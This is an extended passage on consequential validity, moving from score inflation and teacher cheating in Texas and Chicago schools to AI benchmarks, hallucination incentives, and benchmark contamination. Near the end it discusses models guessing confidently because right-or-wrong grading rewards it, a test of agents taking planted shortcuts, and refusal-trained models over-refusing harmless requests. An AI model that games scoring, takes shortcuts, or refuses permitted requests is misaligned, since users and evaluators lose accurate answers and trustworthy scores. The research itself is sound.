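The paper's most surprising finding came from a side study of about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Schools with high average TAAS maths scores did no better than others on a different maths test a few weeks later (a correlation of 0.02). In *Texas TAAS Scores Revisited*, Jon Lorence later used data on all eligible pupils in the state and found moderate to high correlations between the TAAS and a comparable test. Klein and colleagues had warned that the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Lorence's result is a good reason not to generalise from them. It does much less to explain the difference in gains, because two tests can rank pupils similarly even if scores on one of them are inflated.

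Gains on an audit test can also be inflated. Between the mid-1990s and 2011, American pupils gained 0.8% of a standard deviation a year on TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* compares this with NAEP gains of 1.6% a year over roughly two decades and concludes that half of the NAEP gains are probably an illusion. The comparison is rough because the NAEP figure includes reading, which TIMSS does not test. But if NAEP gains are somewhat inflated, the Texas calculation understates inflation on the TAAS.

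Klein and colleagues also found that Texas fourth graders' mathematics scores on NAEP rose by between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations from 1992 to 1996, depending on the group, substantially more than in the country as a whole. Texas pupils did seem to be getting better at mathematics, although TAAS scores exaggerated the gain.

### Chicago and the trend before the test

Comparing scores before and after the stakes went up can mislead if scores were already rising. In 1996 Chicago began requiring pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, before moving up a grade. Those who failed went to summer school and retook the test, and those who failed again usually repeated the year. The city also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and staff at those schools could lose their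 jobs.

Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, incentives and behavior*, estimated the effect of Chicago's policy from pupils' records. He used earlier trends, pupils' backgrounds and their previous achievement to project what scores would have been without the policy, a method he explained for general readers in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago*. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.3 standard deviations above the projection in mathematics and 0.2 in reading. The mathematics gain was about a quarter of the difference in scores between one grade and the next. Scores in other Midwestern cities without such a policy, including Milwaukee and St. Louis, had moved in step with Chicago's until 1996 and then stayed roughly flat. This is strong evidence that the policy raised scores on the Iowa test.

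It is harder to say how much of this was learning. Pupils also took an Illinois state exam, which after 1996 mattered much less to Chicago schools than the Iowa test. Compared with earlier trends, the policy raised Iowa scores a good deal and state exam scores hardly at all. In grades 3 and 6, state exam scores had started to improve before the policy and did not improve faster afterwards. Jacob's 2005 article limits this conclusion to younger pupils, since eighth graders' state exam scores did show some change in trend. Comparing only the total gains over the decade would suggest little score inflation, because Chicago improved about as much on one exam as on the other.

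The comparison with earlier trends better shows what the policy did, because a rise that began before the policy must have had some other cause. Even so, Jacob doubts that it settles the matter. The state exam had more problem-solving and some questions with several right answers. Pupils may also have started to try harder on the Iowa test and less hard on the state exam. Such a change in effort, unlike steady low effort, would affect gains and could open a gap between the two tests even if pupils were learning things that would help on both.

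Jacob therefore looked at individual questions on the Iowa test. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but by only 4.3 on problem-solving. The test weighted the first two heavily, and they are probably also easier to teach. In reading, pupils improved by about 5 points on every type of question. Pupils also left fewer questions blank, which raises scores on a test with no penalty for guessing, but guessing could explain only a small part of the gains.

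Specialists disagree about how much a narrow gain is worth. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard expert on testing, had written that better mastery of the sampled questions is of no interest unless it shows better mastery of the whole subject. Jacob objects that a child who learns to add fractions has learned something valuable, even if the child does no better on other tests. Koretz's standard is the right one for judging a school's claim that its pupils have become better at mathematics. But learning to add fractions still counts as a benefit when judging whether the policy helped pupils.

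The gains have to be weighed against what pupils lost. Jacob found that Chicago teachers shifted time away from science and social studies, where the stakes were low. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where scores often did not count, and held some back before they reached a grade with a required test.

### Gains that appeared on the audit test

In 2001 Congress passed the No Child Left Behind Act, which made every state test pupils in grades 3 to 8 each year and judge schools by the results. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob (2011) measured the law's effects with NAEP scores, which avoided most of the problem of score inflation. Their comparison group was the states that had already been holding schools accountable for scores, where the law should have changed little. They checked whether scores in the other states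 rose further above their earlier trend than scores in the comparison group did.

Fourth graders improved in mathematics by about 0.23 standard deviations by 2007. Eighth graders also improved in mathematics, especially in groups that had been doing badly. Fourth-grade reading showed no sign of improvement. The mathematics result is some of the best evidence that high-stakes testing can help pupils, because the gain appeared on a test that schools had little reason to prepare for. It also fits the earlier *Improving Student Achievement*, in which Grissmer, Flanagan and colleagues compared NAEP scores across states and concluded that reforms had probably caused widespread gains in mathematics, since changes in resources could not explain them.

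### Teachers who changed the answers

Some of the gains in Chicago came from cheating. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, searched every answer that Chicago pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the Iowa test from 1993 to 2000 for classrooms where a teacher or administrator had probably tampered with the answers. One sign was that a class's scores jumped one year and then rose very little, or fell, the next. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same answers to a run of hard questions, or pupils missing easy questions but getting difficult ones right.

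Either sign can occur in an honest classroom, so Jacob and Levitt counted how often they occurred together. Suppose 5% of honest classrooms show the first sign and 5% show the second. If the signs are unrelated, only about one honest classroom in 400 will show both. If many more do, the excess is probably due to cheating. Jacob and Levitt used classrooms with unremarkable results to estimate how often the signs occur by chance, and found serious cheating in at least 4% to 5% of classrooms each year.

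They had good reason to call this a minimum. In the working-paper version, Jacob and Levitt (2002) tested the method by altering pupils' answers themselves. It caught a little over half of the cases in which they crudely changed six answers for half of a class. It found no cheating when they shuffled pupils into imaginary classrooms, where no teacher could have cheated.

In 2002 the head of the Chicago schools invited Jacob and Levitt to try their method of detecting cheating on current results. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes how they chose about 120 classrooms to take a different version of the exam a few weeks later, with central office staff guarding the answer sheets. Some classrooms were suspected of cheating, some had made large gains without suspicious answers, and others were chosen at random. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classrooms, while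 the other two groups kept almost all of their gains. The retest cleared good teachers as well as exposing dishonest ones, and the city opened investigations into 29 classrooms.

Cheating also rose sharply after the 1996 policy in low-achieving classrooms, where pupils and schools had the most to lose, but not in other classrooms. Yet it cannot explain much of the citywide improvement. Even if cheating raised scores by a full standard deviation in 5% of classrooms, the city's average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, compared with the 0.2 to 0.3 that Jacob found.

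### Looking inside the classroom

Test scores cannot show how teachers changed their lessons, so some researchers have asked the teachers. For example, *The Effects of Standards-Based Assessment on Classroom Practices* (Stecher, Barron and colleagues, 1998) surveyed Kentucky mathematics and writing teachers about how the state's new tests had affected what they taught.

In Sri Lanka, education officials introduced a new school-leaving exam in English, hoping it would reinforce new textbooks that emphasised using the language over memorising its rules. *Examining Washback* (Wall and Alderson, 1993) reports on repeated visits to English lessons to see whether it did. The exam affected what teachers taught, and they turned to exam practice as the date approached. But it did little to change how they taught, partly because many of them did not understand the method the textbooks called for. This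 contradicted a common assumption among people who design tests to improve teaching, that teachers will know how to respond.

High stakes can affect pupils directly as well. Heissel, Adam and Doleac measured the stress hormone cortisol in the saliva of low-income pupils in New Orleans during ordinary weeks and weeks with high-stakes tests. Pupils whose cortisol changed most, in either direction, scored 0.40 standard deviations lower than expected. This is a correlation, but if stress did lower their scores, the stakes were a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

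### How rarely test makers report consequences

Few publishers study the effects of their own tests. Cizek, Rosenberg and Koons (2008) checked reviews of published tests in a standard reference work, the *Mental Measurements Yearbook*, and found evidence about consequences for only a few percent of the tests. In *Toward a Dialogue*, Della-Piana, Gardner and Mayne (2018) report that they also found low compliance with the profession's standards for this evidence in their own research. They add that private companies own many educational tests and limit access to the tests and their data, which makes it hard for outsiders to do the research themselves.

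*On Consequential Validity*, a 2021 editorial in the *European Journal of Psychological Assessment*, reports that the idea had attracted some discussion in education but almost no enthusiasm in clinical or occupational testing. It attributes this to a narrow idea of what a test is. If a test is only a set of questions and a scoring rule, its developers have no responsibility for what happens afterwards. In one of the editorial's examples, a company hires people using tests that predict job performance well, but a year later its hiring decisions turn out to be much worse than they should have been with those tests, because managers ignored or misunderstood the scores. Developers who considered the score report and the managers' training part of the test would have had reason to look for this problem.

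The studies of Texas and Chicago suggest that evidence about consequences is not too hard to collect. They came from a research institute and from university economists, who mostly used scores that school authorities had already collected. Such studies may never appear in a publisher's account of its test, so the reviews may reflect who does the work more than whether anyone can do it.

### What the methods require

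The audit comparison needs only two tests of the same subject, with scores on both from before and after the stakes rose. With several earlier years of scores, researchers can also check for a change in trend, and a comparison group that the policy did not affect makes the result more convincing. None of this requires human test-takers, so researchers can use the same comparison on AI models. Jacob's breakdown by type of question also needs the individual answers, and the Chicago retest needed a new version of the exam that nobody could have prepared for. Surveys of teachers, classroom visits and cortisol samples work only with teachers and pupils.

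The audit test also has to stay free of pressure to raise scores. If schools began to drill their pupils for NAEP, its scores could inflate along with those on the state tests, and the difference between them would shrink even though nobody had learned more. The unit of measurement matters too. Klein and colleagues could measure gains in standard deviations because so many pupils took each test. With only a few dozen test-takers, adding or dropping several very weak ones could change the standard deviation, and with it the apparent size of every gain.

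## How the idea reached AI evaluation and how rarely benchmarks apply it

The idea that a test's validity includes the consequences of using it reached AI research through work on fairness, about forty years after Messick's first papers on the idea. The fairness research was about software that scores people, such as defendants, patients and teachers. Researchers later applied the idea to benchmarks, which score AI systems.

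### From scoring people to scoring models

Jacobs and Wallach argued in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) that many of the harms blamed on biased algorithms come from a mismatch between what a system is supposed to measure and what it measures in practice. One of their examples is a kind of model that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care programmes. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but the models predict which patients will cost the most. Black patients had less access to care, so they had cost less than equally ill white patients. Only 18% of the patients one such model picked were Black.

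Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of construct validity, the last of which is consequential validity. They define it as identifying and evaluating the consequences of using measurements, including effects on society. This means asking how using the measurements shapes the world, and "What world do we wish to live in?" They argue that people should not use measurements in settings where doing so would compromise values they want to uphold.

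They credit Messick with the idea, but he counted a bad effect against a test only if a flaw in the test had caused it. Their rule has no such condition, so it implies the inclusive view that all social consequences of test use are part of judging validity. Nearly all their examples would still meet Messick's condition. The cost of care, for example, depends on access as well as illness. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, treats arrests as if they were crimes. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, added up the wages paid into a claimant's account within a one-month window, so someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

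The exception is a kitchen worktop that a designer sets to match a client's standing height. The designer measures the height correctly, but the client uses a wheelchair and cannot reach the worktop. The harm comes from using an accurate measurement for a purpose it did not suit. The inclusive view counts this harm, but Messick's narrower rule probably does not.

Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, examines what happens after people start using a measure. An employer who measures "employee quality" by past salary has decided what good work is, probably without noticing, and lets old pay gaps between men and women affect new promotions. Jacobs calls such decisions governance and describes consequential validity as a feedback loop between a measure and the world. The loop includes washback and the related Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops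 being a good one when it becomes a target. Labels are also part of the loop, because once a company calls a system "fair" under a narrow definition, the unequal results it produces begin to look fair too.

Messick discussed both washback and the effect of names, but he mainly argued that effects help show what scores mean. Jacobs makes the bigger claim that the effects change what the scores mean. Jacobs places the whole loop inside validity, which again implies the inclusive view, though people who hold the other views could accept the part about targets.

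### The demeaning-text example

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, applied the seven aspects to the evaluation of generative AI, which they regard as a problem of social science measurement. Their running example is a test of how much text demeaning to social groups a language model produces. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Then they list language patterns that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Human annotators count how often each pattern appears in the system's output, and the total is the score.

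Wallach and colleagues then go through what might follow from this work. Messick's narrower rule sorts their consequences as follows.

| Consequence | How it comes about | Traceable to a flaw in the scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the chosen groups feel excluded | The team defined demeaning text without consulting them | Only if the team therefore missed something, such as common slurs |
| Annotators burn out | The team required heavy training and too many pilot studies | No, though tired annotators may go on to make errors |
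| Annotators suffer from low pay or distressing material | The team paid or supported them badly | No |
| Other social groups get less attention | The test covers only the chosen groups | Yes, if readers take the score to cover every group |
| The system withholds text that people want, such as help with writing about their own lives | A developer uses the scores to suppress demeaning text | Yes, if the test counts harmless text as demeaning; no, if the count is right and the filter is too crude |

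The definition behind this list is wider than anything in Messick. His broadest passages were about the consequences of interpreting and using scores. Wallach and colleagues also include the consequences of making the test, such as poor pay for annotators, so their view goes further than the inclusive view. They acknowledge that consequential validity has a very different focus from the other six aspects.

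The old complaint that the concept of validity covers too much seems most justified here. Annotators' pay matters, and a company should be accountable for it. But a buyer who asks whether a score is valid wants to know what they can conclude from it about the model, and they would learn nothing about that from how much the annotators were paid.

### A definition closer to traceability

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that someone wants to make about a model. The further the claim goes beyond what the benchmark tested, the more evidence it needs. If a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the claim that it can also solve textbook linear algebra exercises needs much less additional evidence than the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. On consequences, the paper asks whether an emphasis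 on Olympiad problems narrows AI research so that developers neglect other kinds of reasoning, which would be a form of washback.

Their fuller example is GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who see a high score may credit a model with broad reasoning ability when it is only good at structured multiple-choice questions. An employer might then replace workers with technology that cannot do their jobs. Salaudeen and colleagues want GPQA to match the reasoning skills it is meant to measure, with clear guidance on which claims about ability the evidence supports. This is close to the traceability view, because the harm begins when people read too much into a score. The example does not cover an employer who replaces workers with a model that can do the work.

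They also treat consequential validity as one of five separate forms of validity, although Messick said it was not a separate form. Here they follow two of his critics, Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who thought that treating all validity as construct validity hid the practical question of whether a test is useful.

Salaudeen and colleagues at one point describe consequential validity as "whether model deployment leads to desirable outcomes", but this concerns the consequences of deployment rather than of testing. A model can do harm for reasons unrelated to any benchmark, and the harm is a consequence of testing only if a score helped to get the model deployed. The two are easy to confuse in AI because the model being tested is also a product.

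The definition has lost detail as other researchers have copied it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper about using language models to grade the output of other systems, reuses Jacobs and Wallach's list. Its table defines consequential validity as "The consequences of using the measurements obtained from an evaluation". The table gives a test for predictive validity, which is whether scores predict the relevant outcomes, but none for consequential validity. A benchmark maker could comply by describing some consequences, with no way to tell whether they counted for or against the scores.

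Freiesleben (2026) objects to using Messick's approach in AI evaluation. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* argues that the approach mixes measurement with the ethics and practical effects of test use, which makes it hard to say where anyone has established validity. Freiesleben proposes returning to Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network. To test reasoning, a researcher would first set out how it relates to abilities such as working memory, and only then write test questions. This position is close to the separation view, which holds that validity concerns only what scores mean.

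Messick used the nomological network to bring consequences into validity. If a theory of reasoning implies that analysts make fewer mistakes with a better-reasoning model, then the number of mistakes they make is evidence about what the model's benchmark score means. Freiesleben leaves some room for this, and expects the network approach to need help from Messick's tradition if attention shifts to the legal and ethical implications of benchmark scores. That shift seems well under way, since regulators and safety teams already read these scores.

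### Three studies of benchmarks, and what they left out

Studies that check whether benchmarks are valid should show whether AI researchers have taken up consequential validity in practice. Andrew Bean and colleagues began one such study, *Measuring what Matters*, with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. The language model GPT-4o mini then screened out papers that did not fit, and experts checked the remaining 522 by hand, leaving 445 that each introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

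A team of 29 experts then answered 21 questions about each paper. Two reviewers separately coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their agreement was moderate (0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between the percentages below mean little. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16% used any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

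None of the questions is about the consequences of using a benchmark. The closest is whether a paper compares its results with results from a more realistic setting, such as comparing scores on medical exam questions with how well a model supports doctors in practice. The reviewers answered yes for 23 papers. They marked another 119 as already realistic, and the published figure of 31.2% appears to combine the two groups. Such a comparison would show whether scores carry over to real work, but not what anyone did because of the scores.

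The review ends with eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that, choose representative tasks, admit the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. The one on contamination comes closest to consequences. It explains that when many people work to improve on a popular benchmark, their methods come to suit that benchmark in particular, which is washback. The checklist items under it cover only whether models have already seen the questions or similar material. The review also cites an article by Messick called "Test Validity: A Matter of Consequence", but only to support a sentence about features of test design.

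Bean and colleagues warn in their introduction that weak benchmarks lead to misdirected research and to policy without good evidence. This is the traceability view in outline, but they give it as a reason for doing the review and did not check it in the review itself.

The study by Desai and colleagues is a stronger test because its authors include the people in AI research most likely to examine consequences: Jacobs, Wallach, and Sanmi Koyejo, who co-wrote *Measurement to Meaning*. Yet their comparison of 56 benchmarks examined only two of the seven aspects, convergent validity (whether tests of the same thing agree) and discriminant validity (whether tests of different things can be told apart). This is probably because those two can be studied with model scores alone, whereas studying consequences requires data about people.

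The results still suggest where harm might come from. Of the 56 benchmarks, 39 concerned safety, and benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer who trained only for the refusal score might well produce an overcautious product.

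Another benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, has a model guess whether a person earns more than $50,000, based on details such as age, education, race and gender, and penalises differences between groups in the model's answers. A model that has more accurate information about real inequality may score worse, and scores on this benchmark tended to fall as scores on knowledge tests rose. Someone who chose a model by its fairness score might therefore be choosing one with less knowledge. Desai and colleagues did not examine whether anyone had made that choice.

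*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) goes further than the other two. It breaks the reasoning from scores to conclusions into steps, each with its own conditions, and includes a step from a score to a decision. That step is valid only if the rule for acting on scores serves its purpose, treats groups fairly and has no undesirable effects on the wider system. The paper gives the example of standardised tests in schools, which may influence what teachers teach.

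Freiesleben and Zezulka apply this idea to the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families to predict outcomes such as school grades for American 15-year-olds. The organisers received 160 models, and all did badly. The best score for predicting grades was 0.19, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Officials who wrongly conclude that young people's lives are unpredictable may make less effective policy, while those who wrongly conclude the opposite may spend public money on algorithms that fail the people they are meant to help. Freiesleben and Zezulka weigh these risks and accept the results as a warning against expecting much accuracy from such algorithms.

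They draw on each side of the dispute among the three views. Like Cizek, they hold that a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify using it, and that a bad use does not discredit the interpretation. Yet they call the evaluation of consequences an essential part of a responsible validity analysis. They do not extend this evaluation to benchmarks as an institution, leaving to future work how benchmarks shape research communities and who has the power to establish them.

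### What the gap means

None of the three studies measured an effect of using a benchmark. They also don't show that benchmark makers ignore consequences, because none of them counted how many makers discuss the subject. The 445-paper review had no question about it. Most of the papers in that review described a new benchmark, and makers of a new benchmark can predict its effects but can hardly report any yet. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

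Some papers discuss consequences outside the part that deals with validity. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that people could use their findings to argue against testing models for safety at all, but they do so in a short ethics section, which is roughly where Cizek would want that discussion.

Other people may be studying the effects, as economists did for school tests. The AI studies support a smaller claim, that someone could follow all eight recommendations and publish a benchmark without considering what people would do with its scores. Adding a recommendation to consider consequences may not be enough. In school testing, the *Standards* told test publishers to consider them, and few produced any evidence.

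### Pupils and models as test-takers

This borrowing assumes that a benchmark is enough like a school test. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the model to a test-taker and each data item to a question, and note that people draw conclusions from the score that go well beyond the questions. The comparison works well for reasoning about what scores mean, but it is less reliable for consequences, because the people who bear them and the people who control the test are different from those in school testing.

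A pupil who fails a test may have to repeat a year or go without a diploma. A low benchmark score does nothing comparable to a model, so Messick's concern for justice to the test-taker does not obviously apply. His argument about evidence does not depend on that concern. If a hospital picks the model with the best medical score and its doctors then make no fewer mistakes, the hospital has some reason to doubt its interpretation of the score. As with the college and its algebra test, this evidence is inconclusive, because the hospital may have introduced the model badly.

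The closest parallel in schools is a test that judges someone other than the person who takes it. Jacobs and Wallach discuss "value-added" models, which rate teachers by changes in their pupils' scores. The pupils answer the questions but the teachers may lose their jobs, much as a model answers the questions and its developer gains or loses customers. The ratings could be very unstable. One respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience got 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Some schools manipulated their scores, and teachers taught to the test. So washback can occur even if the test-taker doesn't care about the result, as long as someone who does care controls the preparation, and a developer has far more control over a model than any teacher has over a class.

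Unlike teachers, developers also often choose which tests to report and publish the results themselves. Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score on BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, although it tracks reasoning better than it tracks bias. The selection of scores in such an announcement may mislead readers even if every score is correct. Messick's rule can handle this if people treat the whole set of reported scores as one test. A set that covers bias with one doubtful measure leaves out part of what readers think it covers, which is construct underrepresentation.

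Messick expected the people who make and use tests to look for flaws in them. This assumption is harder to apply to AI benchmarks, because a developer has little reason to look for a flaw that raised its own score. Users cannot easily check either, because most did not build the benchmarks they rely on. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that many of the conditions for a valid inference are therefore outside users' control.

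Tracing an effect is harder as well. In Chicago, pupils' records contained their scores, and the city's promotion rules based what happened next on those scores. Effects were almost as easy to trace in the health programmes, since the patients who were passed over were the same ones the model had scored. With a benchmark, the people affected are third parties, such as a programmer who has to clean up a model's code or a patient whose doctor relied on its advice. A developer, a buyer and an operator stand between them and the score, and each had reasons besides the score for what they did. A rule that counts only effects someone has traced to a flaw would therefore count very few. The rule still makes sense as a principle, but it matters much more who has to supply the proof.

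The direction of error differs too. Most of Messick's examples, and the court cases around them, concern people who scored lower than they deserved, such as a pupil who knows the mathematics but struggles with the English. With AI, the worry is often that a model scored higher than it deserved. Messick's two flaws can cause either error, and human tests can also err upward, as when a licensing exam passes an incompetent doctor. Undeserved low scores are easier to notice in people, because rejected applicants complain and anyone can compare hiring rates. Companies don't complain when their models score too high, so an inflated score may go unnoticed until customers are disappointed. In tests for dangerous abilities, the worry is an undeserved low score, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

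Of Messick's points, the one about names applies best to AI, and it may matter more there than it did in schools. Parents who heard the word "maturity" assumed that waiting would help. Freiesleben observes that when people hear that a model can reason, they understand the word as they would for a person and expect related strengths, such as good memory and broad knowledge. That expectation is reasonable for a person, because human abilities tend to go together in ways that psychologists have mapped for decades, but nobody has a comparable map for language models. Freiesleben would start from the human map so that technical terms keep their everyday meaning, but grants that reasoning may relate differently to other abilities in a model, in which case people who hear the familiar word will expect the wrong things.

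Psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens of different tests, but Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using about 1,050 hours of computing on high-end chips. The models came from 31 families, and models in the same family tend to score alike, so the effective sample is smaller than 53. Still, researchers can repeat such tests whenever a new model appears.

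## How benchmark scoring and test-directed training change models

An AI developer can alter the test-taker itself, whereas an honest teacher can raise scores only through what pupils learn. Training a language model usually takes two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, using example answers, people's ratings and tasks that a program can mark. Developers look at benchmark scores during both stages, so washback can begin long before a model is finished.

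### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Language models sometimes confidently state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They blame part of the problem on how benchmarks award points. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a chance p of being right. If it answers, its expected score is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. If it declines, it gets 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even if the answer is a wild guess.

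On a test of 100 four-option questions, two models might each be able to answer 60 reliably. One declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses at random on those 40, gets about 10 right and scores about 70. It ranks higher, although it can't reliably answer more questions than the first and has given about 30 false answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for errors. The benchmark's makers choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the instructions, and take away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that answers can then expect

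p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | Expected points, right-or-wrong grading | Expected points, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Under this rule the guessing model in the example would score 70 − 3 × 30 = −20, while the model that declined would keep its 60. Some exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does, but that harm varies by use. Kalai and colleagues think stating the threshold matters more than choosing the perfect one, because a model can then adjust to whatever threshold the instructions set.

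"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine, Humanity's Last Exam, requires a confidence figure with each answer, but its accuracy score ignores that figure. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than an answer rated fair that contains falsehoods.

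Kalai and colleagues doubt that new tests of hallucination will help much while the main benchmarks stay as they are, because a model that guesses less will lose points on most other tests. By contrast, a developer can stop a model from opening its replies with "Certainly" by adding one test, since dropping the word doesn't lower its score on any other test.

The arithmetic shows what the scoring rule rewards, but not how it affected any model. A model learns to guess habitually only if developers use such scores to choose between versions, or use the same marking as a reward during training. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, are in a good position to know that developers do this. But their evidence is the grading rules, and they don't compare models trained with and without them.

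If the link holds, the effect can be traced to a flaw in what the score measures. A score read as a measure of knowledge also reflects willingness to guess, which is construct-irrelevant variance. Chicago pupils' scores rose slightly in the same way when they left fewer questions blank. When the score is used to judge how far to trust a model's answers, it also suffers from construct underrepresentation, because it doesn't measure whether the model can identify questions it can't answer correctly.

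### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall that does penalise errors. Artificial Analysis is a firm that benchmarks AI models, and its test covers fields such as law, health and software engineering. Alongside accuracy it publishes a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

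The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort. Accuracy rose by 4 points at the same time, so the newer model was not simply declining more questions it could have answered. The firm revised the question set in October, so later figures are not strictly comparable. On the revised set, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rate, 4%, followed by a small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%.

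These rates are easy to misread. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless, and a model with a high rate may make few errors. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It was therefore wrong on about 12% of all questions, which is a small share of the total but more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

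The rate can even rise because a model has improved. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its rate is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still makes only 10 errors, but its rate is now 10/20, or 50%.

The high rates do not by themselves prove that benchmarks taught models to guess. Competing developers face much the same right-or-wrong benchmarks, yet their models' rates range from 4% to 92%. The shared incentive may raise all of the rates, but it cannot explain such large differences between them. Those must come from something the developers do differently or from differences between the models themselves.

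Models also produce falsehoods for a reason unrelated to benchmarks. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Their result applies to calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often things are true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

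The 2025 paper adds that a finished model need not behave this way, because it can decline to answer. Pretraining would then explain where the false answers come from, and grading would help explain why post-training doesn't remove them. This account is plausible, but testing it would take something like the studies of Chicago. For example, researchers could post-train the same model twice, with and without a penalty for errors, and compare how often the two versions guess.

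At least one widely read score now penalises guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the firm's main index on accuracy on AA-Omniscience, and another 5% on the share of missed questions for which a model did not give a wrong answer. Suppose a model knows 40 answers out of 100 and could get 12 more by guessing on the other 60. If it guesses, it earns 5.2 points towards the index for accuracy and none for avoiding wrong answers. If it declines to answer all 60, it earns 4 points for accuracy and 5 for avoiding wrong answers, a total of 9.

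### When test questions leak into training

A benchmark can also affect a model by becoming part of its training material. The crudest form is contamination, where test questions or answers end up in the training data. Freiesleben and Zezulka include independence among the conditions for generalising from a score. The average error on a test estimates the average error on new questions of the same kind only if the test data had no influence on the model. Milder dependence does not always ruin the estimate, but it can widen the margin of error, so the test needs more questions.

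Leaks of test items into training data are hard to prevent because the text can change before it gets there. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which tests whether AI agents take planted shortcuts, reviews the known routes. Training data may contain the items word for word, in paraphrases that a filter for matching strings would miss, or inside another dataset derived from the benchmark.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a large study of training data by researchers then at Apple, ran into the second of these problems. The researchers searched one of their two collections of web text for passages that overlapped with the test questions and removed them. They left the other collection alone because 1.9 trillion of its 6.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) were machine-written rephrasings, in which their method could not have found a match.

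Newer checks for overlap between training data and benchmarks cover meaning as well as wording. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes how researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. They searched for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then assessed whether two tasks were effectively the same.

Leaks affect some benchmarks much more than others. In the study of web text, scores barely changed when the researchers skipped the removal step, averaging 62.5 without it and 62.3 with it. Artificial Analysis publishes some AA-Omniscience questions and keeps others private, so the private ones serve as a kind of audit test. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, and models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions. If developers had trained on the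 public questions to any effect, models would have scored higher on them. On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, leading models could reproduce official fixes from memory.

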